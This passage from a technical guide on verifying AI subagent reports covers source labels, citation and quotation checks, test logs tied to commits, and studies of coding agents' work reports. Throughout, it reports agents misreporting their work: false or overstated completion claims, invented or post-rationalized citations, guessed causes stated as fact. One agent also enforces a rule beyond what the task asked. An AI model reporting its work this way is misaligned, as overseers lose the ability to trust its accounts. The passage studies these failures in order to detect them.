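| PRIME, refusal only | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME with directions (step 4) | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME with directions and added checks (step 5) | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the rules made it report more conclusions, both justified and unjustified. Among tasks that had a justified conclusion, the share in which it reported any conclusion rose from 59% to 99%. In 67 cases it reported a conclusion even though its ledger showed a failed check on every route. Given the same information, two other models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Small-24B, reported unjustified conclusions on 17.7% and 19.4% of tasks. These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may do better.

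The zeros for PRIME follow from the design of the test, as Khosravi and Huo acknowledge. The benchmark uses PRIME's own rules as the answer key, and its checks always return the true value. In general, they prove that

Pr(unjustified conclusion) ≤ Pr(wrong rules) + Pr(wrong check result).

Both terms on the right were zero here, but either can be nonzero in practice. In a further 240 tasks, where a language model judged some of the evidence by reading text, PRIME reported an unjustified conclusion on 4.6% of tasks, about the same rate as the agent without the gate (4.2%). Requiring a second, agreeing judgment lowered PRIME's rate to 0.8%, but added 1.2 model calls per task and slightly reduced the score.

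Wrong rules caused similar problems. A language model wrote routes from the US regulation on when clinical trials must publish their results. With these routes, PRIME with added checks reported too strong a conclusion for 3.2% of 600 trials. The agent without the gate never did, because it settled for weaker conclusions. A run without an agent, on 1,999 trials, produced 70 such errors, 55 of which involved certificates that extend a trial's deadline. The generated rules had left these extensions out.

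In the payment example, the team could decide in advance that B may report "the checkout fix works" only if the test failed before the change and passed after it, and all other tests still pass. A program can check each condition. But the team could not write a complete set of conditions for reporting "customers will pay the right amount". Where the team can write every condition in advance and knows where to look, it may not need an agent. Khosravi and Huo call an ordinary script a viable alternative in such cases.

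### Limits of labels

Outside a system like PRIME, the subagent usually assigns the labels itself, and a model that mistakes a guess for a fact will label the guess as a fact. A label in the report's text also can't prove where a claim came from, because, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally, nobody can determine the origin of a text from the text itself if it could have come from either of two origins. Readers trust a claim introduced with "the tool returned" as they would trust a tool, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends recording a claim's source as structured data that a program can check, instead of as a remark in the text. This helps only if the data point to something the subagent did not write, such as the harness's log of the test run.

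Even correct labels may have little effect on the model that reads them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) reports that a model given source-labeled material answered 45 of 64 questions correctly. After the researchers added five contradictory summaries, also labeled, it answered 32 correctly. When a program kept the summaries out of the input, the model got 45 right again. This pilot tested only one small model, but it suggests that an orchestrator should filter out material it has decided not to trust, since a label may not stop it from using that material.

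A program can also use labels to score a report. Kamelhar's system gives more weight to claims that a tool observed than to inferences. It then divides the weight of the claims that another model accepts by the weight of all claims, with a reduced penalty for contradicted ones. In two sets of tests with one claim per report, this produced the same decisions as equal weights, because the weight of a single claim cancels out. The weights also cancel out when the other model accepts every claim, so a report made up entirely of inferences then gets the same perfect score as one made up entirely of observations.

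Labels can also make reports too cautious. An agent that calls everything inferred, or reports only raw output, avoids being caught overclaiming but leaves the orchestrator to draw the conclusions. In the PRIME experiment, refusal alone lowered the average score from 38.0 to 30.1, because agents stopped at weak conclusions when a few more checks would have justified stronger ones. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong. If B reported only the test output, every statement would be observed, but the report would omit the likely cause, which the orchestrator most needs to know. B should report the cause as an inference, state the premise that charge() raised the error, and point to the stack trace that would confirm or refute that premise.

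## Quotations and web addresses as evidence for research findings

A subagent that does research usually supports its findings with quotations and the addresses of the pages they came from. An orchestrator can test this evidence with four questions:

1. Does the address open?
2. Does the quoted text occur on the page?
3. Does the passage support the claim?
4. Is the source fit to settle the claim?

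Ordinary code can answer the first two, while the last two usually need a model or a person.

Suppose A reports a second finding, that charge() requires a currency in version 4. As evidence it gives the address of the library's online documentation and the sentence "You must pass a currency with every call to charge()." The address opens, and the sentence is on the page word for word. But the site shows its newest documentation by default, and the page is headed "Version 5.0 (preview)", so the quotation does not show what version 4 requires.

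The claim may still be true, so the orchestrator should ask A for better evidence before rejecting the finding. A returns to the release notes it saved earlier and finds "charge() now requires a currency code" on page 42.

| Question | Who can answer it | Online documentation | Release notes for 4.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the address open? | Code | Yes | Yes, as a saved file |
| Does the text occur there? | Code | Yes | Yes, page 42 |
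| Does it support the claim? | Model or person | No, it describes version 5 | Yes |
| Is the source fit? | Model or person, with some help from code | Not reached | Yes, for what the makers announced |

A judge that saw only A's claim and the sentence from the documentation would probably accept the match, because the sentence does not mention a version. The judge also needs the page's title, the nearest heading and the version.

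### Opening the address and matching the text

A real web address can fail to open when a program checks it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that some servers block automated requests with the error code 403. When they tried such addresses in a real browser, 99.7% worked. A checking program therefore needs a third result, "unknown", besides "opens" and "dead". A wrong address can also open, because some sites return a general page when the requested page is missing. Searching the returned page for the quotation catches this.

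Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their own citations. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 5–16%, depending on the model, to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. For such a model, the harness should remove the flagged addresses.

Before code compares a quotation with a page, it has to normalize both by removing differences that do not affect the meaning. A PDF may break a sentence across two lines, and a web page may use curly quotation marks where the subagent typed straight ones. In *Grounded Citations*, Teknium describes a script for the Hermes agent that ignores differences in spacing, capitals and formatting marks but otherwise requires an exact match. Removing more can cause false matches. If the program deleted all punctuation, "10.00" would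 match "1000", although version 4 of the payment library accepts only the second. Even ignoring capitals can cause false matches in programming documentation, where Charge() and charge() may be different functions.

A genuine quotation can also fail to match if the sentence is inside an image or if the program that extracts text from the page skipped a table. The subagent should then look for the actual sentence again. Teknium warns against rewording a quotation until something matches.

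Software can avoid the problem by copying the quotation for the model. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that divides a document into sentences and lets the model point to the ones that support its answer. The software then inserts those sentences, with character positions for plain text and page numbers for PDFs. According to Anthropic, this guarantees that the pointers are valid.

Some claims may still lack a pointer. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for JSON may produce few or no citations, which is awkward for an orchestrator that needs reports in a fixed format. The suggested solution is to have the model write one cited line per field and have code assemble the record.

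### Judging support and fitness

A checker judges whether a passage supports a claim by asking whether someone who accepted the passage would also have to accept the claim. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, break this into steps that a language model can carry out. The model first copies every span of the source that bears on the sentence being checked, and code confirms that the spans appear verbatim in the source. The model then decides whether the spans together support the whole sentence, and partial support counts as a failure. If the sentence fails, the model tries again with feedback on what went wrong.

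This makes the judge's decision easier to inspect, but the judge still makes mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences by the type of error, if any. Their full procedure, which also checks for missing or incomplete citations, matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences. People also disagreed with each other on some sentences, and a third person settled the differences.

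Whether a source is good evidence depends on the claim. A forum post can show that users have trouble with charge(), but it is a poor source for what version 4.0.0 requires. The release notes are a good source for what the developers announced, but only a test can show what the installed code does. Code can help by checking a publication date, a version number or a list of trusted sites, but in most cases it cannot decide whether a source suits the claim.

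Anthropic scores source quality separately from citation accuracy when it tests its Research feature. It says the agents preferred content farms, and that adding guidance on source quality to their instructions helped. Anthropic's published instructions tell subagents to flag speculation, marketing language, unnamed sources and sites that only repeat other sites' reporting, according to the summary in *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts* on jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki. The subagent returns these concerns along with its facts.

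### Measurements of citation accuracy

Researchers worked on parts of this chain before research agents became common. GopherCite, a system that DeepMind published in 2022, supported its answers with verbatim quotations from web pages. Under the "attributable to identified sources" standard, which Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023, a statement is supported if a reader could truthfully put "According to this source" in front of it, whether or not the source is right. ALCE, a benchmark from the same year, tests how well models cite the passages they receive. According to Rao and colleagues, even the best models in ALCE lacked complete support half the time. In a separate 2023 audit of AI search engines, only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported.

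More recent studies measure different failures, and their numbers are easy to confuse. An agent may invent a reference, cite a page that has since disappeared, or cite a real page that does not support the claim. *ReportBench* (2025), a test based on academic surveys, gives examples of invented references and unsupported claims. A model cited a nonexistent web address for a system that counts bus passengers. OpenAI's Deep Research named an author, Kulkarni, who had published on the topic, but the paper was not among the references it cited.

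Rao and colleagues tried to separate invented addresses from dead ones. They requested every address in answers by ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025. If an address failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They counted an address with an archived copy as a dead link and one without as invented. By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of addresses were invented, depending on the model. The archive is incomplete, so some addresses counted as invented may have been real. But the researchers also left out addresses that returned a 403 error, a few of which may have been dead or invented.

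They also report that deep-research agents invented a larger share of their addresses (10.7%) than models with simple web search (4.8%). But nearly three quarters of the deep-research addresses came from one agent, Google's, which invented 13.3% of its addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for simple search.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested biomedical agents and found that they invented references much less often. About 0.7% of the 4,863 references did not exist, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim they were cited for. The judge was GLM-5.1, one of the language models under test. It read only the title and abstract of each paper, so it may have rejected some claims that the full paper supports.

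The broadest comparison, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2026), had 14 models answer research questions and checked each citation. Code tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

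| Agents tested | Invented reference | Dead link | Real page, no support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research (Rao and colleagues) | 13.3% | 5.2% | Not tested |
| OpenAI deep research (Rao and colleagues) | 3.5% | 6.6% | Not tested |
| Biomedical agents (*OpenBioRQ*) | 0.7% | Not reported | 15.9% of real references |
| 11 commercial models (Onweller and colleagues) | 0–6%, including dead links | Included at left | 23–61% failed the fact check |

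The high failure rates in the last row partly reflect a strict test. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the writer may have meant it to support only the last one. A claim also fails if the judge is uncertain. Even so, in both studies that tested whether sources supported the claims, far more citations failed that test than did not lead to a source. An orchestrator that only checks whether the links open would miss most of the bad citations.

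More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as reliable and relevant as before. The researchers suspect that models confuse sources when combining many of them. If so, subagents that each read a few pages and attach evidence to each claim should make fewer such errors, but the researchers did not test this.

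Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source research systems that do divide the work, using 20 questions to trace citation errors to the agents that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the strongest of the three, 58.7% of the sentences that needed support had it. The agents that extracted passages from single documents made mistakes in only 3.8% of passages, but the researcher agents, which combined several documents into notes for the orchestrator, made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences. Part of this gap may come from the small model that AI-Q uses for its researchers.

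The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Most of these were citation errors, such as leaving out a source that the orchestrator had relied on. In another system, MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the identifier of a subagent's notes instead of the original page. Even when a subagent's report is good, the orchestrator therefore has to keep each pointer attached to its claim when it writes the answer.

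### Carrying evidence forward or adding it later

A subagent can keep claims and sources together by recording the evidence when it first reads a page. Teknium's script gives every address a number as soon as the agent retrieves it. The agent can cite only these numbers, and the script writes the list of sources, so the agent never has to write an address from memory. For important work, the agent also saves the page and attaches a quotation, and the script rejects any draft that cites a source without one. The agent marks claims it knows only from training as "unverified".

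The other way is to write the text first and find sources for it afterwards, as Anthropic does with its CitationAgent. According to jc-aiwiki, the lead agent is instructed to write its report without citations, and the CitationAgent may not change a single character of the text. A program compares the two versions and rejects the result if they differ.

This protects the report from accidental edits, but it also prevents the citation agent from correcting a false sentence or softening an exaggerated one. The agent can only leave such a sentence uncited. Because it may also leave common knowledge uncited, a reader cannot tell whether a missing citation means that the agent found no support.

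Adding citations later can also connect a sentence to a page the writer didn't use. Suppose the orchestrator writes that version 4 requires a currency, based on something similar in its model's training data. The citation agent then searches the forty pages that the subagents collected for other reasons, finds similar wording in the documentation for version 5, and cites that page. The citation looks the same as one from an agent that read the page before writing the sentence.

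*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also influenced the model when it wrote the statement. A model may instead take an answer from memory and then look for a page that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. It describes citations added after the text as "unfaithful to the model by design".

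They also tested Command R+, a model that receives sources before it answers. They copied a few words from its answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited, then ran the model again. When the old wording reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases, compared with 12% when they put the words into a random passage.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared the results with runs in which they added no words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

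The citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model, trained to search and answer correctly, did no better. A difference of 7 percentage points or more would probably have shown up in the study, but a smaller one might not have.

This model cited sources as it wrote, so citing while writing does not guarantee faithful citations. The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine the citation, which makes the citation an unreliable record of what the model used. The model may still have used the Ledger article when it answered.

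If an orchestrator checks a cited page and finds good support, the claim has evidence, whether the subagent took the claim from the page or added the citation later. But an agent that searches for agreement may pass over the page that disagrees, and with enough pages it can find something that resembles support for a false sentence. The order also matters if a source turns out to be wrong, because the orchestrator would want to revisit every claim that came from that source, and citations added later would not identify them.

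The experimental evidence for carrying sources forward is modest. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes from AI-Q's researchers with the original passages from the pages the notes cited. On 50 questions, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that were correct rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors for the first measure were about 4 points, so that gain may be due to chance. Simply telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the first measure to 69.6%. Onweller and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison of citing during writing and citing afterwards, which showed a trade-off between how many claims had citations and how many citations were correct.

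The two methods can be combined, with a subagent attaching evidence as it reads and another agent auditing the finished text. To be useful, the auditor has to be free to report unsupported sentences, and it should look for passages that contradict the text as well as ones that agree with it.

### When a genuine quotation misleads

A quotation can match its source exactly and still leave out the part that matters. The sentence "Version 4 does not require a currency" contains the words "require a currency", so a program would accept those three words as a quotation. Requiring whole sentences prevents this, and the sentence is the default minimum unit in Anthropic's citation feature. But suppose the release notes contain the sentences "charge() now requires a currency code. Accounts with a default currency are exempt." If A quotes only the first, the team may change code that would have worked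 as it was.

Hirsch and colleagues test for missing context by asking whether the full document supports an extracted passage. In two systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of passages failed. The same test would work for A's report if the judge received the whole section from the release notes. Returning the sentences before and after the quotation is also safer than joining fragments with an ellipsis, which could hide the exemption.

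Search results cause a similar problem. A search engine shows a short description under each link, and a subagent may quote it without opening the page. The description can be out of date or lack the page's context, so Teknium tells agents to open the page and quote from its saved text. If the page will not open, the subagent can still report the description, but should label it as a search result and claim nothing beyond its wording.

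Pages also change. The documentation site from the example may have shown version 4 at the same address last month, so a passage that A quoted correctly may no longer be there. With a saved copy, the orchestrator can tell a changed page from a false quotation. Hirsch and colleagues check citations against the pages each system logged during its run, which also avoids problems with paywalls and pages that look different on every visit.

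Which copy to check depends on the claim. The saved copy shows what A read, but someone also has to open the current page to find out whether the advice still applies. If A made the saved copy itself, the copy is only as trustworthy as A.

### Several subagents, one origin

An orchestrator may send several subagents to confirm an important finding. Suppose one returns the release notes, another a tutorial and a third a forum answer, all as evidence that charge() requires a currency. If the tutorial and the forum answer are both based on the release notes, the three addresses share a single origin, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

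If three sources each had an independent 10% chance of making the same mistake, the chance that all three made it would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if two of them copied the third, the chance would still be 1 in 10.

Code can find the simplest duplicates. If subagents share one list, Teknium's script gives the same address the same number, even when they write it slightly differently. With separate lists, number 3 in one report may refer to a different page from number 3 in another. A program can also compare pages for long identical passages, which would reveal a copied press release, but it would probably miss a paraphrase or a translation.

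To find those, a subagent has to follow each page's references back to where the information first appeared. It can put that origin next to the address in its report, or write that it could not find one. The orchestrator should then count origins instead of addresses and treat an unknown origin as possibly shared. For charge(), the orchestrator can get better confirmation by having B call the function without a currency in version 4 and check whether that raises an error.

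## Diffs, test logs and command outputs as evidence for software work

When B calls charge() without a currency and the library raises an error, B has evidence from running the software instead of reading about it. This evidence can be stronger than a quotation, but it covers only one run of one copy of the code in one environment.

### What each artifact establishes

| Artifact | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
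|---|---|---|
| Diff | Which lines differ between two versions of the code | Whether the new code runs and does what the team wanted |
| Exit code | How a process ended, by that program's own convention | Whether the process did any useful work |
| Command output | What the command printed | Anything the command did not examine or a filter removed |
| Test log | Which tests passed or failed on the code as it was then | Behavior that no test covers, and any later version of the code |
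| Push message | That a server accepted the changes on a named branch | Whether the team will use that branch |
| Health check | That a running service responded | Which version is running, unless the response includes it |

OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, defines a diff as a set of file changes that a person can inspect, comment on, stage or revert. A diff compares two versions, so the report should name both. A diff can be incomplete because the plain diff command in Git, the version-control program most teams use, leaves out new files that the agent has not yet added to version control.

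Reading the code is a poor way to find out whether it works. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from written requirements. They ran each finished agent on cases its builder had not seen, and a language model separately graded the source code without running it. Excluding the weakest builder's agents, those that scored zero on the unseen cases had an average code grade of 44.2 out of 100, while those that scored above zero averaged 45.8.

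An exit code gives even less information about the result. In the same benchmark, an agent that updates documentation passed every automatic validity check and declared its run complete, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every unseen case. The exit code may also belong to the wrong program. If B sends its test output through a second command that keeps only the last 20 lines, most shells by default report the second command's exit code, which is zero even if half the tests failed.

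### "180 tests passed"

Suppose B's transcript contains these steps:

| Time | What B does |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Changes the four files that C listed so that each converts its prices to cents |
| 14:06 | Runs the tests: 180 passed, exit code 0 |
| 14:09 | Moves the conversion into one shared function, but forgets to delete the old conversion from one file |
| 14:11 | Reports "Upgraded to version 4. 180 tests passed." |

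B did run the tests, and all 180 passed. But since 14:09, one file has converted its prices to cents twice, turning $10.00 into 1,000 cents and then 100,000, so the shop charges the customer $1,000. The test log cannot show this mistake because B made it after the tests ran.

Wang and colleagues found the same problem when they compared the builders' final reports with their transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both example cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. In another case, GPT-5.5 delivered the third of several revisions, but its report described improvements to a file that it had changed only in the fourth. The delivered copy was identical to the one it had started with, so a diff of that file would have been empty.

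B's sentence is true but leaves the reader to guess what the tests ran on. Each wrong guess leads to a different mistake, so a claim about software has to name four things:

- The object, which is the particular program, service or branch. The 180 tests may cover the shop's website while its phone app has separate payment code.
- The revision, which is the exact version of the object. B tested the code from 14:06 and delivered the code from 14:09.
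- The conditions, such as the installed libraries, the settings and the test data. B may have listed version 4 in the project's requirements without installing it, so the tests still ran with version 3.
- What remains unchecked. If the tests replace the payment provider with a stand-in, nobody has tried a real payment.

After rerunning the tests, B could use these details to write: "At commit 4e1b7c2 of the website, all 180 tests passed with version 4.0.0 of the payment library and a stand-in for the payment provider. I have not tried a real payment or a refund on the provider's test system."

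### Matching a log to a revision

A Git commit is a saved state of the code. Git computes each commit's identifier from the saved files and their history, so changing any file changes the identifier. To show which version of the code was tested, the subagent should first commit its changes and confirm that no uncommitted ones remain. It should then print the commit identifier and run the tests in a single command, so that the identifier and the test log appear in the same output.

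The orchestrator can then compare the identifier in the log with that of the commit it is about to accept. If they differ, the log is stale evidence but may still be useful, because a diff between the two commits shows what changed after the tests. If B only corrected a spelling mistake in the documentation, the result probably still holds, but the edit at 14:09 changed how the shop calculates prices.

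The identifier doesn't cover anything outside the repository, such as the installed version of the library or the contents of a database, so B's command must print those details too. The comparison also assumes that B ran the command.

OpenAI built a related practice into Codex. The May 2025 announcement, *Introducing Codex*, states that Codex provides "verifiable evidence of its actions" by citing terminal logs and test outputs. The *Codex system card* states that OpenAI trained the model to do this.

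The announcement includes the model's standing instructions, which require Codex to add citations to its final response if it has opened files or run commands. A file citation gives the path and line numbers, and a terminal citation gives an identifier for the output and its line numbers. When Codex proposes changes to a repository, it cites files in its summary of the changes and terminal output in its section on testing. A reader can therefore check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the cited lines of the log.

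OpenAI's instructions also address B's mistake. If the repository's own instruction file lists checks, Codex must run all of them after its last code change, even if it changed only documentation. It must also commit all its changes. If Codex follows these rules, the last test log comes from a run on the delivered code. But the citation format has no place for a commit identifier, so a reader has to rely on the order of events. A user may also tell Codex to skip tests to save time.

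The announcement does not report how often the cited lines support the text, and OpenAI still considers it essential that users review the code themselves. An example prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* warns the model that comments with wrong line numbers will be rejected, but a comment with the right line numbers can still be wrong about the code.

### What goes wrong in real work reports

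Yang and colleagues studied false and unsupported claims in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who work in public repositories and chose to publish their logs. An earlier study had marked 1,221 passages in these conversations as inaccurate self-reporting. Yang and colleagues kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error.

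This left 395 claims from 297 cases. For 56 of the claims, the records did not show the state of the work clearly enough to establish what had gone wrong. Two researchers independently sorted the other 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.757, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | What the report gets wrong |
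|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Quantities | 11 | A number, or what it counts |
| | Action history | 13 | Whether or when the agent did something, or what it changed |
| | Check outcomes | 21 | The result of a check |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Source | 3 | Where information came from |
| | Object | 13 | Which feature, service or setting the work concerns |
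| | Artifact state | 12 | Which version contains the work or produced the result |
| Overstated task success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Completeness | 110 | A required part is missing |
| | Condition handling | 71 | The promised behavior fails under a condition the claim covers |
| | Intermediate results as proof | 56 | A real edit or check does not establish the effect claimed |
| Faulty explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Causes | 25 | The agent presents a possible cause as established |
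| | Technical rules | 17 | The agent states a wrong rule about how software behaves |

Some claims have more than one label, so the numbers add up to more than 339. The shares may differ for errors that nobody noticed, because the sample includes only claims that a user challenged and an agent conceded.

In most of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent had done real work and had a result to show for it. One agent was asked to update a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that a team reviews before merging it. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the project's main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, and then found the right repository.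 The 225 tests were evidence about the code, but they could not show whether it had been pushed to the right place.

In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy." The health check had succeeded, but its result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started. Another agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR," but the team had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix. In both cases, comparing two commit identifiers would have revealed the error.

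An agent's claim that software will work may not hold under the user's conditions. One user needed a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, to start without hanging. The agent tested the plugin's start-up with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Another agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The new default never applied because the service's user interface always requested 100 results.

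An agent can also remove the important part of an output before reading it. One agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting problems, and kept only the lines containing "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean." The Biome line shows that the program ran and changed nothing, but Biome can print it even when it has found problems. A later check did find a formatting error.

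In one case, an agent investigating why an audio player made no sound delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component *might* not be receiving audio. The agent's final report stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio. Nobody had tested the component separately, and a later workaround bypassed too many parts to show which one was faulty. An orchestrator can therefore turn a subagent's careful report into an unfaithful claim by dropping the word "might".

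### How common the errors are and what they cost

To measure how often reports contain such errors, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. This yielded 435 work reports within the study's scope. One researcher compared each report with the transcript up to that point, and another checked the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

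By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The researchers present these figures as a description of their sample, not an estimate for the whole collection. They could not tell whether some claims were faithful, so the count may miss some errors. The developers were also early adopters working in public repositories, and results may differ for company projects.

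The researchers traced what happened after the challenge in 286 of the admitted cases:

| Follow-up per case | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.2 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded agent time | 12.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

This excludes time the agent spent waiting for the user. It includes time spent repairing the software as well as correcting the report, so a more honest report would have saved only part of it. In the pull-request case, for example, the agent would still have had to push its changes to the right place.

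A language model also labeled more of the users' messages as dissatisfied in these cases (40.3%, compared with 17.9% in other sessions). Broken software probably accounts for some of the difference.

A wrong statement can outlast the conversation if the agent saves it. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The wrong total was also in the project's status file, where a later agent might have read it. Correcting the file required another pull request.

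### Wording that matches the evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that a completion claim specify the artifact or revision, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. For the plugin, they suggest a report that begins "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms." and then states that start-up in OpenCode still had to be checked. For the Biome case, they suggest showing the output line next to the claim so that readers can see how little the line establishes.

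A correction should also keep whatever was right. In one report, an agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, but at one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting code. The agent should list the button as unfinished and keep the other six in the report, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide real work.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such wording changes what recipients decide. They suggest an experiment that keeps the work the same and varies only whether the report is overstated, accurate or overly cautious. An evaluator should give all three versions the same credit for the task but different scores for the report.

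### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims before anyone acts on a report. FaithDetector receives the report and the transcript up to that point, identifies the checkable claims, and compares each with the records, using the four categories as a guide. It returns a judgment on each claim with the evidence and the reason.

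For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published rates imply that about 480 of these claims were unfaithful.

| Measure | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 59.7% (about 290) | 87.0% (about 420) |
| Alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |
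| False alarms | About 80 | About 40 |
| Macro-F1 | 80.4% | 93.1% |

The last measure, macro-F1, combines missed errors and false alarms into one score and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the saved code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, but asking the simple question did not.

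Some of the false alarms result from FaithDetector's stricter standard of evidence. An agent reported that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The file had not existed before, the installation succeeded, and npm normally creates this file. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked for the file. In a report with labels, the agent would mark this claim as inferred, and listing the folder would settle it.

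The same researchers devised the categories, built the detector and labeled the test claims, so the labels and the detector may share some errors. The two methods differed in other ways besides the categories, so the test doesn't show how much the categories contributed. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It also needs the transcript, which the harness would have to supply.

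### Why other studies report lower rates

Wang and colleagues compared their builders' final reports with the builders' own transcripts, files and test feedback. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one. In all nine, the builder claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the builder admitted partial completion or failure, which suggests that an orchestrator with little time should check claims of success first. But the sample is small. Even if the records contradicted 13% of such reports in general, a sample of 21 would include no contradicted reports about one time in twenty.

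*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a page of rules in a repository controls what coding agents do. Dhuri wrote small repositories, had four agents work on them with the rules, without them, or with a neutral page of about the same length, and checked the results with hidden tests. Across 504 steps, the agents claimed completion 209 times. Dhuri counted a claim as an over-claim if fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. There were 11 over-claims, all made by Codex CLI when it had the rules.

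| Study | What it counts | What makes it a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real sessions | At least one claim is false or unsupported | 37.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 61 final reports on building or improving agents | The builder's own records contradict the report | 14.8% |
| Dhuri | 209 claims of completion in small repositories | Fewer than half of the hidden tests pass | 5.3% |

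Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. The reports in the FaithDetector test contained almost six checkable claims on average, and a single unfaithful one, such as a wrong count, puts the whole report among the 37.2%. Going by the approximate count of 480, only about 20% of the individual claims were unfaithful. Wang and colleagues counted only contradictions, so they excluded claims that lacked support. They also excluded reports that described the builder's own tests accurately, even if the finished agent later failed on unseen cases. Dhuri's measure excludes wrong explanations, misattributed results, and claims of completion when at least half of the hidden tests pass.

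The tasks differ as well. An agent can only overclaim success when it has fallen short, and this rarely happened in Dhuri's repositories. Their main application files had at most 123 lines, and the agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests without the rules. With the rules, Codex CLI passed fewer than half of the hidden tests in 12 steps and claimed completion in 11 of them. The low overall rate of overclaiming therefore doesn't show that agents admit failure when it occurs. However, these 12 steps come from only four repositories, and the later steps in each inherited the first mistake, so they are not independent observations.

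### Weak and edited tests

In each of those 11 steps, the claim that all of Codex CLI's own tests passed was true. One of Dhuri's rules required an idempotency key for any request that a caller might repeat. This is a code that lets the software recognize the repeat and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Codex CLI applied the rule even to parts of the software where the task had not asked for a key. Its own tests matched this interpretation, but the hidden tests followed the task description and sent no key, so most of them failed.

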